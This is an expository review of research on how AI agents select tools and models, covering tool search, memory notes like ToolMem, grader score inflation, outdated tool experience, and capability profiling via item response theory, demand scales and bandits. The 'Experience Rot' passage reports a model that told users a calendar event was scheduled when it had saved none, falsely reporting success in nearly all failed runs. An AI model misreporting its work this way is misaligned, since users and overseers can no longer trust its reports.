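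The format of the inputs mattered most. Given two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field, the models chose the one with `recipient_id` over the one with `to` in 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was called `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35% to 51%. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests an account number, while the user had supplied an email address. Adding the same short explanation of the fields to both tools removed its disadvantage. The models' preference was therefore partly a sensible inference from poor documentation, which the developer can fix.

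The same experiments provide the best evidence that choosing by description works when the descriptions state a difference that the request depends on. When the user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second in the list. But when the tool they needed also had the `recipient_id` field, three of the models chose that tool in only 53% to 67% of trials, although the other tool couldn't do what the user had asked.

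Li, Qiao and Gao turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so these models may do better in normal use. But more reasoning might not help, since o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most easily swayed of the ten models Faghih and colleagues tested.

### Why larger libraries make it harder

The descriptions in a large tool library take up a lot of space in the model's input. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, 58 tools from five common services take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. With thousands of tools, the descriptions no longer fit.

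The other problem is that a larger library contains more tools that look alike. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models became about ten percentage points less accurate at picking the right tool as the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *JTPRO* (2026) compared libraries of 500 and 1,000 tools and found that with the larger library, models mainly got worse at choosing the tool. When they chose correctly, they still filled in the inputs well.

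A search program that shortlists a few tools helps the controller but adds another step that depends on descriptions. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes how near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, can push the right tool off the shortlist or, if it stays on, make it harder for the controller to recognize. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), doubling a library from 4,000 to 8,000 tools reduced a simple search method's score from 0.496 to 0.415, where 1 means finding every needed tool and nothing else.

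Even so, letting the controller search for tools often works better than showing it every tool. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that stronger models handle long tool lists better.

### Searching a library of thousands of tools

In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe a search system that their company, Arcade, runs over about 8,200 tools. The controller describes a task in ordinary language and receives the full definitions of the five best matches instead of the whole list.

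The search has two stages. The first combines a keyword ranking, based on the words a tool's listing shares with the task, with a neural network that compares their meanings. This stage is fast because it processes the task and the tool separately. In the second stage, a slower model reads the task together with each leading candidate and reorders the candidates. Arcade trained both models on examples of tasks paired with tools that accomplish them, so the ranking depends on more than the wording of the descriptions.

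Partee and colleagues tested the system on ToolRet, a public benchmark with 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools. They counted a search as successful only if the top ten results included every tool the request needed. This standard is strict but realistic, because an agent that has to find a record and then edit it can't finish with only the editing tool. The system succeeded on 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for keyword ranking alone. A controller that relied on one such search would therefore be missing a necessary tool for more than half of the requests.

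The results were much better in a test closer to Arcade's own business. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did office tasks using services such as Gmail and Salesforce, and its first search returned every necessary tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93%. But these searches covered only 100 tools, and the sessions repeated the same 30 tasks. In most of the misses, the agent hadn't asked for a tool it would need, so ranking the search results better wouldn't have helped.

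Codex completed about as many tasks with search (276) as with a fixed list of all 100 tools (273), but search lowered the combined bill for Codex and a second agent, Claude Code, by 13.6%. Every search adds a step, however, and Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper for libraries of fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

Search can also return several plausible tools without showing which one will help. BRIA, a method from *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), lets the agent try candidates in separate branches and inspect the results before it adopts one. Trying tools provides evidence that no description can, but it requires extra calls and suits a database query much better than a tool that sends emails.

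## ToolMem, an agent that keeps notes on each tool's strengths and weaknesses

A controller that tries out tools can also record how well each one worked, so it doesn't have to repeat the trial. Xiao and colleagues built ToolMem to keep these records as short written notes. The controller reads the relevant notes before choosing a tool for a new task. Its parameters don't change, so everything it learns about a tool is in text that a person can read and correct.

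### How a result becomes a note

Each note starts from an *experience*, which is a task, the tool's output and feedback on that output. Suppose the task is to draw a market stall with a sign that reads "Eco Market". SDXL-Base produces a picture, and a person scores it from 1 (no match with the request) to 5 (an exact match). A language model, GPT-4o mini, then receives the score and writes an explanation of it, guessing at the person's reasons.

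The model then turns the experience into a general statement about the tool, in one of four categories. These are "proficient at", "good at", "bad at" and "weak at", which can also stand for +2, +1, −1 and −2. For example, SDXL-Base might get the note "good at rendering short text" if the sign is legible, and Midjourney might get "bad at rendering short text" if it garbles the same sign.

After each new experience, ToolMem finds the six notes in each category that are closest to it in meaning, and the model revises them in light of the experience. The model can add a note, correct one, merge several or delete a repetition. Simply adding a note each time would soon fill the memory with near-duplicates. The model's instructions are to look for general insights and to keep the notes' existing content unless the new feedback explicitly contradicts it.

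When a user later asks for a poster that says "Farm Shop", a search retrieves up to twelve notes per category for each image generator, including those about short text. The controller uses these notes to predict each generator's score and picks the generator with the highest predicted score.

In one published example, SDXL-Turbo was asked to draw "A pair of socks, one is striped, but the other is not". ToolMem predicted a score of 3, because its notes described the tool as bad at fine contrasts between similar objects. SDXL-Turbo drew two striped socks, and the human rater gave the picture a 2. ToolMem's notes covered this kind of mistake, but ToolMem underestimated how much it would lower the rating.

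### Predicting a tool's score

Xiao and colleagues tested the notes on outputs that two public benchmarks had already collected and scored. The text tools were six language models answering questions from BiGGen Bench, with 211 tasks for writing the notes and 485 for testing them. The image tools were six generators from GenAI-Bench, with 200 tasks for writing the notes and 800 for testing them.

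The researchers compared ToolMem with two simpler methods. One gave the controller only the tool's name and a generic description, such as "a large language model". The other added the twelve most similar past tasks with their scores, but no notes. The table shows the average error for text, in points on the five-point scale.

| Tool | Name only | Past examples | ToolMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.546 | 1.085 | 0.551 |
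| Llama 3 70B | 0.571 | 1.115 | 0.610 |
| Qwen 110B | 0.602 | 1.155 | 0.600 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.625 | 0.924 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.004 | 1.008 | 0.932 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1.769 | 1.381 | 1.080 |

The agent's average error was 14.8% lower with ToolMem's notes than with only the tool's name. But about 91% of that improvement came from one tool, the tiny Qwen1.5 0.5B, and nearly all the rest came from Gemma 2B. For the four stronger models, the average error was 0.586 without notes and 0.587 with them, and the error rose for Llama 3 70B.

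Without notes, the controller probably expected far too much of Qwen1.5 0.5B. Giving it the model's average score on past tasks could have corrected much of that, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this simpler profile. The notes did add some information about which tasks suit which tool. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from −0.007 without notes to 0.405 with them, and predicting the same average for every task couldn't have produced that correlation. But a correlation of 0.405 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the scores.

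The gains for images were larger and more widespread. The average error fell by 28.7%, from 1.35 to 0.97 points. The error again fell most for the weakest tool, Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 1.645 to 0.944, compared with a drop from 1.009 to 0.934 for DALL-E 3. Scored past examples alone brought the average error down to 1.04, about four fifths of the improvement, so turning them into notes added only a little more. For DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, the examples worked better than notes. For text, the same kind of examples made predictions worse for five of the six tools.

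### Choosing between two tools

The researchers then used the predicted scores to choose between pairs of tools, counting only tasks on which the tools' actual scores differed. For text, accuracy rose from 0.06 with the name alone to 0.27 with notes, and for images it rose from 0.09 to 0.33.

The figures are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing because a choice counted as correct only if the controller predicted a higher score for the better tool. Every predicted tie was therefore an error. With only a generic description of both tools, the controller must have given them the same score on most tasks, so the rise from 0.06 to 0.27 shows mainly that notes led it to give the tools different scores.

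A real controller has to pick a tool even when the predictions are tied. If ToolMem was right on 27% of the text tasks, wrong on 10% and tied on 63%, tossing a coin for the ties would bring its accuracy to 58.5%. If it was wrong on 30% and tied on 43%, the same rule would bring its accuracy to 48.5%. Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of ties, so the actual accuracy under this rule could be above or below 50%.

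The paper also doesn't compare ToolMem with always picking the stronger tool. In any pair, one tool does better on at least half of the tasks where the scores differ, so always picking that tool is right at least 50% of the time. ToolMem, with ties counted as errors, exceeded 50% on only two of the eleven pairs. One was Qwen 110B against Qwen1.5 0.5B, where it scored 62%. All its correct choices in that pair were for the larger model, so a controller that always used the larger model would have done at least as well.

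DALL-E 3 appears in three of the five image pairs. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) found that, on 527 GenAI-Bench requests, human raters preferred DALL-E 3 to the other generators for nearly every skill except negation, where the request says what a picture should *not* contain. Notes could improve on always using DALL-E 3 mainly by identifying exceptions like this.

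Better tool choice also doesn't prevent other mistakes in delegation. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) studied a memory that suggests which tool to call next. When the researchers replaced its suggestions with the correct tool at every turn, many tasks still failed. Only 4% of those failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In the rest, the agent made an unnecessary call, missed a necessary one, called tools in the wrong order, or passed the wrong inputs.

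### Where the feedback comes from

In the text experiments, GPT-4 wrote the feedback for the notes, and the test also used scores from a GPT-4 model as the correct answers. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a note that leads the controller to expect high scores from a wordy tool will look accurate. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's scores may contain biases that human ratings wouldn't. The image experiments are more convincing in this respect because people supplied the scores.

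Even an accurate score can mislead if it comes from a single attempt. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that DALL-E 3's images had an average human rating of 4.03, and that picking the best of nine images for each request raised the average to 4.61. The same tool can do well or badly on the same request by chance, so a note based on one image may reflect luck rather than the tool's ability. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which accidental successes, or errors by the evaluator, got into the lessons that agents wrote for themselves.

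In everyday use, there is often no one to score the output, so a language model usually does it. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store their past answers with a score from a language model and reuse them later. The graders scored wrong answers too highly, and the agents relied most on the wrong answers with the most inflated scores.

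A simple model shows how grading errors compound. Suppose the chance of retrieving a stored answer with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a smaller T makes the score matter more. The memory holds 90 correct answers that each score 1 and 10 wrong answers that each score 0, and T is 0.5. The wrong answers then make up 1.5% of retrievals. If a lenient grader gives each of them 0.8 instead, their share rises to 6.9%. The agent then copies some of them into new answers, which the same grader scores and stores.

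Asadolahi and colleagues show that inflated scores do harm even when an agent retrieves memories by their similarity to the task, as ToolMem does, if the agent trusts higher-scored memories more. Inflated scores wouldn't change which notes ToolMem retrieves, but a note describing a tool as "proficient at" a task because of a generous grade would have the same effect. The problem may be milder when a controller grades another tool's work instead of its own, though the difference may be smaller if the tool is a similar language model.

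Using a stronger model as the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. In the memories that Asadolahi and colleagues examined, stronger graders were more accurate overall but still tended to overrate the same wrong answers. Checks that fail in different ways from the model, such as running a program or looking up a fact, work better. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, an agent without memory got 52.4% right, one with self-graded memories got 54.0%, and one that also corrected inflated scores got 56.9%. Self-graded memory therefore helped, but less than half as much as memory with corrected scores.

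Two other systems get their evidence from other sources. *RouteProfile* (2026) has a language model write a profile of three to five sentences for each candidate model from that model's benchmark scores, so the controller doesn't have to grade anything. In *Phronix*, by Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), an agent stores procedures it has worked out, but a program first checks that the code compiles. The system counts a newly researched method as working only after measuring it on separate examples. Checks like these suit software much better than pictures or essays.

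### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its notes

ToolMem's merging step keeps the memory short, but each rewrite can lose a detail or add a false rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using notes on how to solve problems. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then wrote notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, updating the notes after each solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles when given the notes. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

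Newer models given full control of their own notes showed a similar pattern on a longer stream of puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to 80%, but ended at 68%, lower than its score without notes.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models merged experiences that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ToolMem, a note like "good at rendering short text in large letters" could similarly become "good at rendering text". *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that agents fail only when they have a memory. It distinguishes false notes from sound notes that the agent applies to the wrong task.

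ToolMem may be less vulnerable because it rewrites only the notes closest to each new experience. However, its tests stopped after about 200 experiences per tool, and nobody has shown whether its notes would stay reliable after thousands. The safest remedy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was to keep the original records. Agents that could choose between keeping a record and summarizing it mostly kept it, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize every time.

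Several systems from 2026 do keep such records. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) files every call under the tool's name, with its inputs, result, cost and a model's evaluation. *EATS* (2026), a method for medical agents, stores which tools the agent used in each case and a score from −1 to 1 for how much each call helped. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) still rewrites its lessons, but it stores those from successes and failures separately and requires a summary of the supporting evidence for each lesson.

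### When a tool changes

Xiao and colleagues assume that a tool's abilities stay fairly stable, and they warn that updates could make old notes misleading. Suppose Midjourney's developers release a version that renders text well. The controller's notes still list text as a weakness, so the controller sends every request for a sign to SDXL-Base and never gets the feedback on Midjourney that would correct the note. A tool that gets worse is easier to detect, because the controller keeps using it and gets feedback on its failures.

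Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested how agents respond when a tool's reliability changes without notice. The agents had three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the tool descriptions never changed. After a switch to a group that had not been reliable before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used a reliable tool and completed the task on 39% of turns, and GPT-5.5 did so on 87%. GPT-5.5 did this largely by brute force, calling tools from all three groups on about half of the turns.

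Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. The success score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each switch. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but only from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini. So a simple rule for revising beliefs about tools can help a great deal if the model can follow it.

An update can also change how to call a tool. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use a calendar, a task list and a mail program, then changed one detail of the interface. In one task list, priority 1 went from the highest to the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain what such numbers meant, models with no experience of the program succeeded on 63% of tasks, models with up-to-date experience on all of them, and models with experience from before the change on 23%.

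Models often kept calling tools the old way even when they had the new tool description. After a calendar's `attendees` field was renamed `guests`, one model kept writing `attendees`. The calendar accepted the request and saved an event with no participants, and the model told the user that the event was scheduled. When the documentation was complete, the model falsely reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

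Out-of-date experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points when the models stored it as notes or scripts, compared with 53 points when they kept the full earlier conversation. Models with notes also checked the documentation more often.

With the old experience still in the conversation, the obvious remedy of adding a version number and a notice of the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the user's request, raised it to 99%, but only to 25% when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling the model to check what the program had saved led to 91% success when the documentation had the answer and 69% when it didn't, but it took at least twice as many model calls. A calendar entry is easy to check this way, but checking a picture or an essay means judging its quality, which again raises the problem of who does the grading.

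The program changes in these experiments were artificial, but a real update had a similar effect. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tested agents on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and found that memories built on version 15 made several agents worse at the same tasks on versions 16 and 18. But memory doesn't always slow adaptation. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where some tool commands stop working partway through, a lasting memory cut Qwen 3.6 27B's outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.38 to 2.76.

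*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls version tracking for stored tool records essential but rarely implemented. *AnyAct* (2026) instead calculates each tool's success rate from recent runs only, and ranks a tool lower when that rate is low or the tool fails several times in a row. It doesn't penalize a new tool until there are enough runs to judge it. This works well when a tool breaks, but a tool that improves after being ranked lower can recover only if the controller still calls it occasionally.

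## Estimating capability profiles from records of past successes and failures

An estimate of a tool's success rate is more reliable when it is based on more runs. If a tool has succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, its estimated success rate is 0.7, but a tool with a true rate of 0.5 or 0.85 could easily produce the same record.

### Counting successes

Statisticians often handle this uncertainty with a *prior*, an assumption about the rate before any trials. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, it leads to this estimate m and standard deviation:

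m = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

SD = √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3))

A tool with 7 successes in 10 trials gets an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13. A tool with one success in one trial also gets an estimate of 0.67, but its standard deviation is 0.24, so the controller should rely on the second estimate much less.

Comparing two tools takes a lot of data. To tell a tool that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, a developer needs about 290 trials of each. That many trials gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good tools. Telling a 75% success rate from an 80% one takes about 1,100 trials of each tool.

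Testing both tools on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the better tool gets right everything that the weaker one does, about 80 shared questions are enough, because the better tool is right whenever their results differ. If their mistakes are unrelated, sharing the questions leaves the number needed almost unchanged.

These figures are for one kind of task, so a profile covering twenty kinds at this level of detail would need 5,800 trials per tool. The more elaborate methods are all meant to reduce that number by using results on one query as evidence about others.

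### Nearest neighbours

The simplest of these methods looks up how well each tool did on similar past queries. A neural network called an encoder turns each query into a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get nearby vectors. For a new query, the router finds the k past queries with the nearest vectors and averages each tool's results on them.

Suppose the new query is "Find the area between y = x and y = x²", and the router has six past queries on record. The distances here are invented.

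| Past query | Distance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area between y = √x and y = x | 0.1 | wrong | right |
| Area under y = x³ from 0 to 2 | 0.2 | right | right |
| Volume of a cone | 0.4 | wrong | right |
| Translate a menu into French | 1.1 | right | wrong |
| Summarize a news story | 1.2 | right | wrong |
| Make a letter more polite | 1.3 | right | wrong |

Tool A has the better overall record, with four successes to tool B's three. But on the three nearest queries, tool A succeeded once and tool B succeeded every time, so with k = 3 the router picks tool B. With k = 6 it would average over all six queries and pick tool A.

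The choice of k is a compromise. With only three results and a uniform prior, the estimates are 0.80 for tool B and 0.40 for tool A, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.20. A larger k gives steadier averages but includes queries less related to the new one.

The method also assumes that a tool does about equally well on queries with similar vectors. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) argues that this is largely true of language models, and that it explains why a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router matches or beats more complex ones. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour router was among the top two of 21 methods on all five of their benchmarks. But similarly worded queries can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, "Is 1,000,003 a prime number?" is much harder to answer without a program than "Is 91 a prime number?"

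### Item response theory

Psychologists who design exams use *item response theory* to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from a record of who answered what correctly. *IRT-Router* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each query as a question.

The probability that a tool succeeds on a query is

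p = σ(a·θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the tool's ability and b is the query's difficulty. The *discrimination* a determines how much ability matters for that query. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose first that each tool has a single ability θ, which is 1 for a cheap tool and 2 for an expensive one, and that a is 1 for every query. On an easy query (b = −2), the cheap tool succeeds with probability 0.95 and the expensive one with probability 0.98. On a hard query (b = 2), the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.50. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, using the expensive tool instead of the cheap one adds about 1.5 cents of expected value on the easy query and about 11.6 cents on the hard one. If the expensive tool costs nine cents more, it is worth calling only for the hard query.

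This example also shows how raw success counts can mislead. A controller following this policy would record a success rate of 95% for the cheap tool and 50% for the expensive one, although the expensive tool is better at both kinds of query. Estimating query difficulty and tool ability together can correct for this if the controller has sometimes sent similar queries to both tools.

But if each tool has only a single ability, θ, the tool with the higher θ has the higher probability of success on every query where a is positive, because a·θ − b increases with θ. Difficulty changes the size of the gap between the tools but not their order. A model like this can't describe a calculator that is better than a language model at sums but worse at essays.

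Describing a specialist therefore requires several ability values. With two, a·θ means a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. A query with a = (1.5, 0.2) and b = 1 depends mostly on the first ability. A tool with θ = (2, 0) has a·θ − b = 3 − 1 = 2 and succeeds with probability 0.88. A tool with θ = (0, 2) has a·θ − b = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and succeeds with probability 0.35. If the query had a = (0.2, 1.5) instead, the two tools would swap probabilities.

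Standard item response theory estimates a question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from people's answers to it, so it can't predict anything about a question nobody has answered. Routers constantly receive such questions, so Song and colleagues calculate a and b from the question's text instead. An encoder turns the text into a vector, and one set of weights turns that vector into one difficulty and 25 discriminations. A second set calculates each model's 25 abilities from a short written profile of its developer, release date and main features. Training adjusts both sets of weights to fit the recorded results of 20 language models on eight sets of questions.

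A second version of the router names each of the 25 abilities. It groups similar training questions, and a language model decides which abilities each group requires by looking at five examples. For a new query, the router averages these labels over the query's five nearest neighbours. The labels could show a developer why the router chose one model for a mathematics question.

Such explanations need some caution. Song and colleagues assume that more ability never lowers the chance of success, but the first version's formula for *a* allows negative entries. If training makes an entry negative, a higher score on that ability lowers the predicted success rate.

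The router's choices also look more one-dimensional than its 25 abilities suggest. With most of the weight on performance, it sent 80% of the hardest third or so of queries to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest to a slightly weaker and cheaper Qwen model. A router that scored each model on a single ability could have produced almost the same pattern. This may be partly because the pool consisted of general-purpose language models and a few coding or reasoning variants. Separate abilities would probably matter much more in a pool that included a calculator and a protein-structure predictor.

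### Profiles built on rated demands

The abilities in item response theory are the numbers that best fit the records, and they can change when developers add models or questions to the pool. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the scales in advance, with rubrics for rating questions on 18 demands. Eleven are demands for general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

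Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus of five of the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the questions by their level on that scale and leave out any question with a higher level on another scale. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts 50% success. In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

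This ability figure doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the researchers repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability figure, would stay the same. The figure also doesn't depend on other models' results, so a developer can profile one tool without retesting the others.

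The profiles help explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 or 5, it gets 13.3%. The science questions in GPQA require less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but the model gets only 59.1% of them right because they demand a lot of scientific knowledge.

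A low score in one ability can be enough to cause failure. In an example from the 2025 version, a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) is predicted to fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low and the surplus in the third doesn't help. In IRT-Router's formula, a surplus in one ability can make up for a shortage in another. For the query with a = (1.5, 0.2) and b = 1, a tool with θ = (0, 15) would succeed with probability 0.88, despite having none of the ability that the query mainly requires. Treating each ability as a separate requirement is often more realistic for specialist tools, since skill at chemistry can't make up for being unable to read the question.

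Zhou and colleagues made their predictions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rather than with either rule. They trained it to predict each model's success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average success rate for every question.

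Across 15 language models, the score averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for benchmarks absent from training. A Llama model trained to predict success from the full text did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, and a simpler method based on word vectors fell to 0.74. The ratings probably transfer better because a demand for logical reasoning means much the same in a law exam as in a puzzle, even though the wording differs.

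The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. This matters for delegation because the rule V·p − c uses the value of p, not just the ranking of the questions.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using these predictions for routing, but a high AUROC for each model doesn't guarantee good choices between models. If two models both answer every easy question correctly and fail every hard one, a predictor that detects only difficulty would have an AUROC of 1.0 for each, but its predictions would give a router no basis for preferring either.

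In the ability profiles, larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason scored higher on logic and mathematics, even at 7 billion parameters. A router could therefore use a small reasoning model for questions that need careful logic but little specialist knowledge. The scales cover only tasks expressed in text, so image generators and protein-structure predictors would need their own.

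In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) built a router that uses similar readable features, including task type, difficulty and required knowledge, alongside a vector of the text. A neural network predicts each model's quality minus its weighted cost. Because the training targets include cost, a developer has to retrain the router to put more weight on price or to account for a supplier's price change. A profile that estimates only the probability of success avoids this retraining, since the controller can subtract the current price when it makes each choice.

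### Profiling a new tool

Developers release new models so often that retraining a router for each one is impractical. IRT-Router can estimate a new model's abilities from its written profile, without any trials. Song and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not among the 20 models used to train the router. The router predicted whether Haiku's answers would be correct with an accuracy of 0.67, but its AUROC was 0.62, so the profile gave only a weak indication of which questions Haiku would get right. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a router that always predicted success would also score 0.67 if the model answered 67% of the questions correctly.

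A short test gives better evidence. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a method that needs only a set of test questions with known answers:

1. Before the new model arrives, an encoder turns a large collection of past queries into vectors, and a program sorts them into K clusters of similar queries. This step needs no answers.
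2. The program assigns each test question to the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. The new model answers the test questions, and its profile is the share it gets wrong in each cluster.
4. When a user sends a query, the router finds the query's cluster and picks the model with the lowest value of error rate plus weighted cost.

Adding a model therefore means running it on the test questions and storing its error rate for each of the K clusters. For example, a new model might get 5% of the questions wrong in an arithmetic cluster and 40% in a legal one, while the old model gets 15% and 20% wrong. If the two models cost the same, the router immediately starts sending arithmetic questions to the new model and keeps sending legal questions to the old one.

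Choosing the number of clusters involves the same trade-off as choosing k in the nearest-neighbour method. A single cluster gives each model only an overall error rate, so the router sends every query to the same model, while many clusters leave only a few questions for estimating each rate. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that how many more errors the router makes than the best possible router is limited by how far a model's chance of error on a single query can differ from its average in that query's cluster. Clusters that mix easy and hard questions therefore make the profile less useful.

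The test set in their experiments contained 10% of each dataset, which is small only in comparison with the training data. One dataset, RouterBench, has about 36,500 prompts in the version that Agrawal and Gupta used, so its test set would have had roughly 3,600 questions. Spread evenly over 20 clusters, that would be 180 questions per cluster, enough to estimate an 80% success rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With only 100 test questions, each cluster would have five and the standard deviation would be 18 points. A few dozen questions can show that a new tool is very bad at something, but they can't reliably show which of two good tools is better.

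On EmbedLLM, a dataset with answers from 112 models, the clustering method routed among models absent from its training almost as well as a router trained on all of them. The nearest-neighbour method did worse because the new models had results only on the test questions, and it could not use the larger collection of queries without answers.

When Jitkrittum and colleagues built the profiles from ordinary chat conversations and tested the routers on exam-style questions, the best router used seven difficulty attributes of each query, such as whether it needs several steps of reasoning. Its highest accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 54.5% for a router using clusters based on general text vectors and 51.9% for one that ignored the query. The differences are small, but they agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that ratings of a query's demands transfer better than its wording.

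A controller could also combine a written profile with a short test by using the profile as the prior. If the profile suggests a success rate of 0.8, the controller can treat it as 8 successes in 10 imaginary trials. If the tool then succeeds in 5 of 10 real trials, the estimate becomes 13 out of 20, or 0.65. Each further trial reduces the profile's weight in the estimate.

### Learning while in use

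A test set takes time to build and may not resemble what users ask. A controller can instead learn from its everyday calls, but each call shows only how the chosen tool did on that query. If the controller always picks the tool with the best record so far, it may never again call a good tool that failed its first few calls.

Mathematicians call this a *bandit* problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must divide the coins between trying out machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Bandit methods make this trade-off by favouring tools whose success rates are still uncertain.

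One common method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each tool's estimated success rate and picks the tool with the highest total. Suppose the bonus is two standard deviations, tool A has succeeded in 70 of 100 calls, and tool B in 1 of 3. With a uniform prior, tool A's estimate is 0.70 and its total is 0.79. Tool B's estimate is 0.40, but its standard deviation is 0.20, so its total is 0.80 and the controller tries it again. If tool B fails, its total drops to 0.69 and the controller returns to tool A. If it succeeds, its total rises to 0.88 and the controller calls it again. Another method, Thompson sampling, draws a random success rate for each tool from the range its record supports and picks the tool with the highest draw.

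Both methods try tools whose accuracy is uncertain often at first and less often as the records grow. During these trials, some users get a worse answer than the tool with the best record would have given them. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, calling a tool that is right 60% of the time instead of one that is right 70% of the time loses an average of five cents per call.

A bandit method can also detect when a neglected tool improves, which ToolMem's notes could not do. To do this, the controller has to give old results less weight, so that its uncertainty about a tool grows when it stops calling that tool. Suppose an image generator succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts at drawing signs. Its total, with the same bonus, is 0.28, and the controller won't use it again while better tools are available. If the controller later counts those attempts at a tenth of their original weight, the total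 rises to 0.71. That may be enough for the controller to try the generator again, which would show whether an update has fixed the problem.

The best tool depends on the query, so the controller needs a *contextual* bandit. LinUCB, a method from 2010, calculates both the estimate and the bonus from the query's vector. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, it chose a model that answered correctly 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 77.0% for the best router. But the benchmarks contain every model's result on every training query, so the other routers could learn about all the models without running trials. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how LinUCB would do in everyday use, where a controller sees one result per query.

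A bandit method's estimates, like ToolMem's notes, become inaccurate if a language model grades the results too generously. The method also suits only tools whose failures do little harm, such as a second search engine but not a new payment tool.
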